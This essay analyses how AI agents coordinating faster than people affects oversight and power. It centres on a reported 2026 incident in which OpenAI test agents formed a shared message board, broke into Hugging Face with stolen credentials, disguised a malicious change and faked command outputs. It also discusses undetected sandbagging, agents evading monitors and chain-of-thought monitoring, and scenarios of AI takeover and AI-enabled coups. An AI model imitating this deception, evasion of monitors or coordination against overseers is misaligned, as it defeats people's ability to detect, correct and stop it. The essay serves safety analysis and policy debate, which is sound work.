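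Most of this matches OpenAI's own account, and it is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from every commercial product. But the essay overstates one point, since the agents' budgets varied widely and recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were about to run out. Its main argument also concerns why the agents acted, not how well they coordinated. They divided up work and changed plans together, whether or not they had anything like a will of their own.

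Wijk and colleagues' doubts matter more for premise (4), that larger coordinated groups achieve more. They think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. Their best evidence is the experiments a lone agent couldn't have run, because it would have stopped before learning the result. But they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They also warn that their AI assistants may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

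A controlled test could give isolated agents the same tasks and the same total computing budget as a group with a message board. The test would have to measure useful discoveries as well as final scores, because in this incident the agents had the answers they needed before most of the group had formed.

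## What faster coordination means for human oversight

The last steps of the argument are that the people who supervise AI agents stay at human speed, and that oversight therefore weakens. Oversight means that people can find out what the agents are doing, judge it, and stop it in time. The case for expecting trouble has four premises, each with an objection:

1. Supervisors must understand what agents tell one another. But they could judge a team by its results or its actions and ignore the talk.
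2. Agents write more than people can read. But people can read a sample, or have software read everything.
3. Agents acting together can do harm before a person reacts. But an automatic limit can react as fast as the agents do.
4. People can't read some channels at all. But developers choose the channels and can insist on text.

### Judging agents by results and actions

Most managers check their staff's results, such as whether a bridge stands or the accounts add up, rather than reading their messages. This works for AI agents too if the results would reveal any harm. Checking results would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, which left the agents' test scores unchanged.

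The agents' actions were easier to notice. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to something scanning its research network. According to OpenAI, staff traced the scanning to the same cybersecurity test and found that agents were using shared software as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response still didn't realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs the company missed or failed to act on.

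So watching actions was enough to detect trouble, but it did not convince anyone that the trouble was serious. Agents' messages can help because they may reveal a plan before the agents carry it out. In July, for example, one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes a similar point about single models, whose written reasoning can be far more useful to a monitor than their actions and outputs alone.

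### Reading 70,000 messages

One person spending 30 seconds on each of the July group's 70,000 messages and files would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all. A 150-character message takes only about eight seconds at normal reading speed, but the agents wrote in abbreviations, and many messages make sense only alongside earlier ones.

Five people reading at once could have kept up, however, since the board received about 580 messages an hour on average and one person reads 120 an hour at this pace. Covering nights and weekends would have taken about 20 staff. But each reader would have seen only a fifth of the messages during a shift, and the team would have had to share its findings at human speed.

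Supervisors can also notice something big by reading a small random sample. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. If someone had spent five minutes reading ten of them, picked at random, the chance that none concerned the attack would have been 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

Sampling is bad at finding rare messages. If only seven of the 70,000 messages had described a dangerous plan, someone who spent a full working day reading 1,000 at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the seven. The board grew from a single agent's request for ideas, which a sample would almost certainly have missed.

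Messages are also a small part of what agents write. Transcripts include their reasoning and actions too, and those from July often ran to many millions of tokens. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person would need about 158 hours to read one transcript. Reading the 1,300 that the investigators received would take more than a century of full-time work.

### How the investigators coped

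Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. On the last visit they could process 400 million tokens a minute, so the model could in principle have read those four billion tokens of transcripts in ten minutes.

The investigators used AI agents to search the data and bring back short passages for a person to read, often with one agent managing many others. The agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to rely heavily on the agents, although they call such agents "often unreliable".

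To check how complete their collection of transcripts was, they looked for the transcript of the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also tested their method of dating actions against the exact times of 20 of them, which OpenAI retrieved.

Some mistakes still went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. One analysis agent summarised this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive.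 A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is an AI model that reads what other agents write and do, and alerts a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI already used monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

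This claim is about monitors that OpenAI's researchers had improved after the incident, using what they learned from it to better recognise this kind of behaviour. We can therefore infer little from the result about how the monitors would handle a different kind. An alert also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it, as the one on 27 June showed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

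With a monitor, people have less to read but still have to judge the alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 running agents, people have 300 false alarms to check, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. A warning that comes a day before a problem is much less useful if people have to find it among hundreds of false alarms.

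Monitors can also share the blind spots of the agents they watch. If two independent monitors each miss a tenth of dangerous plans, both will miss only one in 100. But if the second monitor is a copy of the first, it may miss exactly the same plans and add no protection. Similarly, if a model treats approval from other agents as permission to break into a server, a monitor built on that model may not flag the break-in.

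The investigators had this problem themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

A monitor from another company should share fewer blind spots with the agents it watches, but it might also understand less of what they write. The July agents could follow one another's abbreviations because they were similar, and a monitor similar to them would also find the abbreviations easier to follow.

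### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets are a precedent for machines that interact faster than people can react. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.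 Within four and a half minutes, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%.

The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but the pause broke the loop and gave buyers time to return.

Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved sharply, and when they all withdrew, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

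US regulators needed nearly five months to reconstruct the flash crash of May 2010, even with detailed trading records. They may still have missed part of the cause. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the 2010 findings had not identified, and alleged that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

US exchanges now halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts trading across the whole stock market for 15 minutes.

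Trading halts trap people who need to sell and leave everyone else less sure what assets are worth. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to a research note by SEC staff, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Traders may also rush to sell before a halt begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, because they had closed the market early on two of those days.

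Trading programs are mostly rivals without a joint plan, so the flash crash is evidence about speed but only weak evidence about coordination. It does show that an automatic halt can work before anyone understands the problem. But an exchange processes every trade on its own computers and can watch a single number, the price, for signs of trouble. A supervisor of AI agents may lack these advantages. The closest equivalent may be activity on systems the agents share, such as a sudden jump in the number of agents writing to one folder. In the long term, OpenAI aims for severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

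The attack on Hugging Face was slow by comparison. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly one every 12 seconds. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. People had days to react but didn't know they needed to, so better detection would have helped more than a faster response.

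Some decisions during the attack were much faster. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's new procedure aims to send an alert within 30 minutes and gives staff another 30 to assess it, so the whole process could take ten times as long as that deadline.

### Channels that people can't read

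A person could in principle read every message on the July board. If agents exchanged their internal numerical states instead, there would be no text to read. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2026) reports that compressing such messages made models run up to 24 times faster, which gives developers a reason to adopt this method. Zhou (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, asks whether developers should build models for more structured communication from the start. Deployed agents still seem to write to one another in text, so the loss of readable messages is a forecast.

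Current models usually write notes to themselves, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This has already begun to change. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do more reasoning without writing anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

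OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

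The company adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of this drop could be because Astra writes less down.

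The loss of control over this safeguard came quickly. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking could steer its chain of thought as instructed only 0.3% of the time in long passages, and considered this a good sign for safety.

Part of the explanation for Astra seems to be a design called recurrent depth. A language model passes information through a series of layers before it produces each token. With recurrent depth, the information goes through some layers more than once, so the model does more processing between written tokens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers would have to write down an intermediate result about ten times. If it used each layer twice, it would do so about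 five times, and if it used each layer ten times, it might not need to write anything until it had finished.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has replied that Astra's processing is at most about twice as deep as that of GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is a good answer to the claim that Astra thinks entirely in private, but it is less reassuring about later models. He expects monitoring to get harder for reasons other than the architecture, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his view that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

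Less readable reasoning would weaken oversight of a team even if all its messages stayed in text. In the six-minute deadline case, the messages alone would show that one agent said "GO" and another went ahead. Only the second agent's reasoning shows that it had doubts and that it treated the message as authorisation. Such details also matter when people assign blame. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

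### Proposals to keep agents readable

A draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, suggests that agents exchange messages in ordinary language and that each translate them into its own internal format. The stated reason is practical, as updating one agent's data format would then no longer break its exchanges with others. Grimes (2026), in *AI-to-AI Communication and Secret AI Code Must Be Stopped At All Costs*, argues on safety grounds that people need a record they can read, though he offers this as a warning and not as a technical standard.

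Other proposals aim to keep models' reasoning readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), about 40 researchers, including Pachocki, called readable reasoning a promising but imperfect opportunity for safety. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model and to publish the results, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) recounts. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 went further, writing in an open letter that companies should not make models harder to monitor while still relying on monitoring for safety.

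In November, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree to limit how powerful their models become until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Under voluntary restraint, a company that keeps its models readable may fall behind one that doesn't. A shared limit would address this problem.

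Businesses may keep AI agents' messages in text more for practical reasons than for safety. Text works between agents from different companies, which gives businesses their own reasons to keep it. Those reasons mostly disappear inside a single company whose agents all run on the same weights, so rules would be needed to keep messages in text there.

### Remedies and what they slow down

Most remedies give people more time by slowing something down. They differ in what that is.

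| Remedy | What it slows | What it leaves at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of agents | Growth of the group | Each agent, and messages among those allowed |
| Limits on channels | Messages and shared files | Each agent's own work |
| Complete logs | Almost nothing | The agents and their communication |
| Human approval at set points | Selected actions | Everything between those points |
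| Independent investigation | The developer's later decisions, if it acts on the findings | The agents, until then |

A cap on team size may do little harm to performance, since several small teams did better than one large team in Wang and colleagues' tests. But a cap would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The number of agents that could reach the same software mattered instead. If OpenAI had divided 30,000 agents evenly among 30 sealed environments, no message board could have connected more than 1,000 of them.

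Limits on channels can hinder some kinds of communication much more than others. If the software had allowed each July agent ten entries an hour, posting an average file of about 180 entries would have taken 18 hours. Ordinary messages would hardly have slowed, because each agent sent only about 50 over five days. OpenAI is also restricting its research systems to a short list of approved network destinations. That makes leaks less likely, but it may not have stopped the July board, which ran on software that agents had permission to use.

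AI agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because complete logs of what they say are easy to keep. Colleagues settle a great deal in corridors and on the phone, so anyone who investigates a failed bank has to rely partly on what people remember or admit. AI agents that communicate in text leave a copy of every word. At 150 characters each, 70,000 messages take up about 10 megabytes, and software can search them in seconds. Few inquiries into a human organisation have had a record of what hundreds of participants were thinking as they acted.

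This reply is strong for investigations but weaker for prevention, which requires someone to read the record in time. The record also has to be complete and genuine. Most of the July transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them the agents had faked the output of some commands. Developers therefore need to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

Human approval works only if requests are rare. If a person had spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the job would have taken about 293 hours. Checking only the riskiest 1% would have taken about three hours, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are. People who approve hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them properly. OpenAI's coding product can have another model check requests for extra permissions first. In OpenAI's early experiments, this check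 would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. That saves time, but the checking model may have the same blind spots as the agents. Approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to, since one July agent mistook a teammate's "GO" for authorisation.

Independent investigation comes too late to stop an incident but can change what a developer does next. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the narrower July investigation, Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether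 OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Outside scrutiny has since become more regular, but companies still set many of its terms. In September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessments (Center for AI Safety, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Anthropic's first resident evaluator, Accenture, is also its business partner (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

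OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

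Investigators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to investigators.

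Even a fast investigation can lag behind development. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about six weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI released Astra eight days later.

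## What faster coordination means for the balance of power

According to the argument set out at the start, power shifts to whoever directs the agents, or to the agents themselves. But a group's power also depends on its opponents' strength. An army that doubles in size gains no advantage if its enemy doubles too. The argument therefore applies differently to each pair of opponents: AI systems and people, a few plotters and the rest of their country, large firms and small ones, and rival states.

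### AI systems and people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity by numbers. His post, Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second. The same amount of computation would then give

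10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, which uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers would keep growing.

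Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the copies coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argues only that they could succeed. He uses the same assumption to answer the objection that, if many companies and governments run AI systems, each might count on its own to defend it against the rest. He replies that this gives no protection if the AI systems all side with one another. Carl Shulman similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that many safety plans rely on one AI to police others, which fails if all of them want a takeover and act at the same moment.

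Human rebels struggle to act at the same moment, because whoever moves first is easy to arrest. Karnofsky compares AI systems to people before a civil war, who mostly stay quiet until they see a chance to win together. Faster communication between AI systems would shorten the dangerous period between the first move and the mass uprising. But the systems would also have to plan the uprising without a monitor noticing or any of them reporting it, and speed doesn't help with that.

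Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed AI takeover in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He said that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

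He expects such systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion and politics, drones and robots, and new weapons. The political advantage is the most relevant to coordination. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. During an attempted shutdown, an ordinary person might not know whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. AI systems could therefore gain by making it harder for people to coordinate, even if the systems didn't coordinate especially well themselves.

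Christiano's argument requires less coordination than Karnofsky's, because each AI system Christiano describes is already more capable than any person. Karnofsky's human-level copies would threaten humanity only if a great many of them cooperated.

Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. In September he had put it at 4%, with 15% over three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He says any such number is a subjective opinion, so these figures are best read as signs of how worried he is.

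He also thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people won't believe such an incident could grow into one that humanity can't recover from. He lists several ways it might end sooner, such as the agents getting the score they wanted and having no further use for control, or people noticing in time.

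Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is far more sceptical. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he puts human extinction by AI on a par with aliens landing tomorrow, and he blamed science fiction for the fear. Science fiction may explain why the idea is popular, but that explanation doesn't address Karnofsky's arithmetic.

A better reply is that AI systems depend on computers and electricity that people own. A recent AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and uses about a kilowatt, so it could run ten of the copies in the example above, at 100 watts each. All 317 million would need about 32 gigawatts, the output of around 30 large nuclear reactors, so they couldn't run in secret. But ten thousand copies would need only one megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can draw.

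Karnofsky expects the copies to get round this problem by persuading or threatening people into renting property for them, or by faking their records so that they seem to be working for the company that runs them. Both are possible, but a group that has to hide or pretend can't use its full numbers openly, so its success depends first on deceiving people. A shutdown would also require governments and companies in many countries to coordinate in switching off systems their economies relied on, and any that refused would gain an advantage over the rest.

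Faster communication between agents also doesn't speed up physical processes. Concrete still has to set, and researchers running a drug trial still have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. Rodriguez summarises a reply from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues that car factories could switch to making robots, as they switched to weapons in wartime, while AI systems coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Wartime conversion was quick by ordinary standards, but Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached a rate of one aircraft an hour only in 1944. Even if AI cut those three years to one, people would have months to notice the factories. This delay gives less protection against attacks that need no factories, such as sabotage of the software that runs a power grid.

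### A few people and everyone else

People plotting to seize a country need soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep carrying out orders, and any of these people can refuse or warn the other side. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers, but many of their conscripts heard President de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios and refused to follow them. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, a special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

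The need for helpers limits plots because the risk of betrayal compounds. If each person who must know about a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

0.95ⁿ

for n people. It is 77% for five people, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100. Large plots therefore rarely stay secret, and small ones have too few people to run a country.

*AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff who might object with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and if that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have sole access to a model that is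 much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

The argument depends less on fast coordination than on obedience and cheap labour. An army of robots that communicated no faster than human soldiers would still remove the soldiers' power to refuse. Speed matters mainly because it gives opponents less time to organise. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters rush to the radio station to convince everyone that they have already won. If AI systems secured every ministry and broadcaster within minutes, opponents might have no time to make an appeal like de Gaulle's.

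Plotters would still need people to patrol streets and guard prisons until machines can do it, and most armies are a long way from replacing their infantry. But an AI-enabled coup would need fewer human helpers. By the formula above, cutting a plot from 100 people to 20 would raise its chance of staying secret from under 1% to over a third, so even partial replacement could be dangerous.

AI systems could also make coups harder. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with coups, every copy may refuse, whereas plotters can usually find some soldiers who will obey. Davidson and colleagues propose this training as their main safeguard. They also want developers to let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and they want several groups to have access to the strongest models. They think governments should set rules for their own use of AI and require military systems to obey the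 law rather than one leader.

A rule to obey the law works best when everyone agrees what the law is. Coup plotters often claim to be defending the constitution, and each side may have the support of a judge or a minister. Human soldiers who disagree about who is in charge may split or stay in barracks, which gives politicians time to settle the matter. If every unit runs on copies of one model, they may all reach the same conclusion within seconds, even if it is wrong.

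Anyone who uses AI to attempt a coup also risks losing control of the AI. According to one comment on *AI-enabled coups*, to seize power the plotter has to trust AI systems and can't easily use people to keep them in check. If the systems have other aims, the coup gives them an opportunity to act on those aims. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but many plotters in history have been careless.

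### Large firms and small ones

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate what AI workers could do as a group. A company could copy an AI manager as often as it liked, which it can't do with its best human manager. A central copy could read reports from every department and send out copies of itself that already know the plan. Because these copies could exchange internal states instead of memos, Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's.

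The reasoning behind this prediction goes back to Coase's point that using a market has costs. A firm keeps adding activities until it costs as much to coordinate one more inside as to buy it from outside. Suppose buying any task from outside costs t in searching, negotiating and enforcing a contract. Coordinating the nth task inside costs a × n, because each new task has to fit in with all the others. The firm stops growing when these are equal, at

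n* = t / a

tasks. With t = £1,000 and a = £10, it takes on 100 tasks. If AI reduces a to £1, the firm grows to 1,000 tasks. But if AI instead reduces t to £100, the firm shrinks to ten. If both costs fall tenfold, it stays at 100, and all that changes is that everything gets cheaper.

Faster coordination favours large firms only if it lowers the costs of coordinating within firms more than between them. Pathways AI predicts that it will, because companies will let each team's agents learn from their work and then average the agents' weights so that everyone in the company benefits. Rival companies couldn't do this with each other without revealing their secrets. A "CEO agent" could then draw on what every department had learned, but could deal with outside suppliers only through contracts and messages. Pathways AI also predicts that more people will make a living on their own with the help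 of agents, but that capital, data and internal coordination will favour large firms overall.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues emphasise the opposite effect in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They expect agents to make markets much cheaper to use. A person who needs a part might get quotes from three suppliers, while an agent could ask 3,000, compare their terms and draft the contract. (Pathways AI uses the same phrase, "Coasean singularity", for a world of huge firms.) Agents could also clog the market with requests, because sending one takes almost no effort. A supplier that receives 3,000 requests for every order may stop answering most of them.

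The evidence from earlier technology is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues found in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) that firms in US industries that invested heavily in computers tended to become smaller within a few years. This suggests that computers had helped coordination through markets more than management within firms. Pathways AI draws the opposite conclusion from the longer history, and some of today's largest firms are technology companies. Both conclusions could be right if computers first helped firms buy from suppliers and later helped a few of them run worldwide operations.

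The costs inside a firm may also fall less than Patel's picture suggests. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, he asks how large the "parallelization penalty" will be when teams of agents divide a problem so that no single instance sees all of it. Market costs, too, include more than communication. A supplier who makes a part that only one customer can use may fear that the customer will demand a lower price once the factory is built. A merger removes that fear but faster negotiation doesn't, which is one reason to expect large firms to survive even in very efficient markets.

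Patel doesn't conclude that one firm will take over the whole economy. A firm needs an outside test of whether its plans work, and profit and loss provide one. A firm with no competitors would lose much of that test, and its copied managers could all repeat the same mistake for years.

### States

Armies want faster decisions because an enemy who is still reacting to the last move can't easily counter the next one. Coordination also makes the same weapons more effective. Suppose an air defence can shoot down ten drones a minute. It can destroy all 30 drones in an attack if they arrive evenly over three minutes, but if they are coordinated to arrive within one minute, 20 get through.

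Current systems are more modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software from Swarmer that lets drones decide among themselves when each one strikes. The Journal called these groups swarms, but most had three drones and some had eight. They are far smaller than OpenAI's agent teams, partly because somebody has to build, transport and launch each drone.

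AI can also shorten planning at headquarters. In the same month, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an Air Force experiment in which software proposed ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to propose three. He said not all of the software's plans were workable. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, far longer than the staff took to write their three. An army therefore gains most of the speed only if it checks the plans much less or not at all.

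Competition makes it tempting to stop having people check decisions. Two rival states might both prefer that people check every decision, but if one stops, the other has to respond faster or risk losing, and each knows that the other faces the same choice. In a podcast 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warn that AI could force dangerously short response times in nuclear decisions, even if it leaves deterrence intact.

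*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times the speed. The crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed launching a nuclear torpedo, would have had less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

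The Cuban Missile Crisis shows why leaders need time as well as information. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds as they argued, and some of the delay let each government find out what the other would accept. Faster analysis could have helped them, but only if they had still taken the time to think about it.

AI models may be poor substitutes for those advisers. Zvi's *AI #157: Burn the Boats* describes simulated crises in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other. They used nuclear weapons, at least tactical ones, in 95% of the games, accidents happened in 86%, and no model ever surrendered. Human experts have been much less aggressive in similar exercises. This is a good reason not to give such a model authority over weapons, but it is weaker evidence about what models would do in a real crisis, because a model may treat the exercise as a game with no consequences.

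Leaders can take time over their slowest decisions if they don't have to fire first. A country whose submarines can survive an attack loses little by waiting a day to confirm that the attack was real. The same podcast discusses whether AI could find mobile missile launchers that now hide successfully, or help a country break into its rival's nuclear command network. Either would make the threatened country less confident that it could retaliate, and so increase the pressure to act quickly. The flash crash stopped when an exchange automatically paused trading. Rival states have no equivalent authority to impose a pause, so they would have to agree on one in advance.

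### Do rivals have the same means?

Each of these arguments depends on one side having an advantage that its opponent can't quickly copy. Large firms gain little on small ones if both can rent the same model, and a second state can buy or build drones too. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how long a lead lasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that on recent trends, the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because running them gets ten times cheaper and the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold. At that rate, a company three months ahead of an equally rich rival could run about 2.2 times as many AI workers, and a company a year ahead 25 times as many.

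A lead that long could be decisive, but theft could also erase it in a day. Christiano argues that AI companies don't protect their weights and research well enough to stop a state such as China from stealing them. He considers this dangerous because a company can no longer make the world safer by pausing once its model has leaked. Gibbs reports that one of the worst situations Christiano foresees is the US deciding AI development has become unsafe when an adversary already has the technology. The US would then have to choose between continuing anyway and stopping while its rival carried on. Theft would preserve a balance between the two countries but make it harder for either to keep control of its AI systems.

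Equal access to AI doesn't protect people in every case. If two countries' AI systems coordinate with each other, as Karnofsky assumes, the second country's systems add to the threat. And a coup depends on who has access within one country, so citizens gain little protection from a foreign government having the same model as the plotters.

### Would copies stay on the same side?

Unlike Bostrom's copy clan, real copies often work for people who want different things, such as the two sides in a lawsuit. Pathways AI predicts agent teams that take orders from several users at once, which could cause conflict within a team. Copies that learn on the job would also become less alike until someone merged them again.

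Whether copies of a model help each other also depends on the kind of goal they have. Christiano thinks current training produces models that want high scores, and each copy may want one only for itself. In July this didn't set the agents against each other, because one agent's score didn't reduce another's. If they had been competing for a single prize, their shared training would have given them less reason to help each other.

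An uprising of AI systems would need copies to share a goal whatever their users tell them. If every copy would rather have AI systems in charge, their different jobs won't stop them from acting together once they see an opportunity. Nobody has shown that current models have such a goal, but no reliable test exists that could rule it out. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit it.

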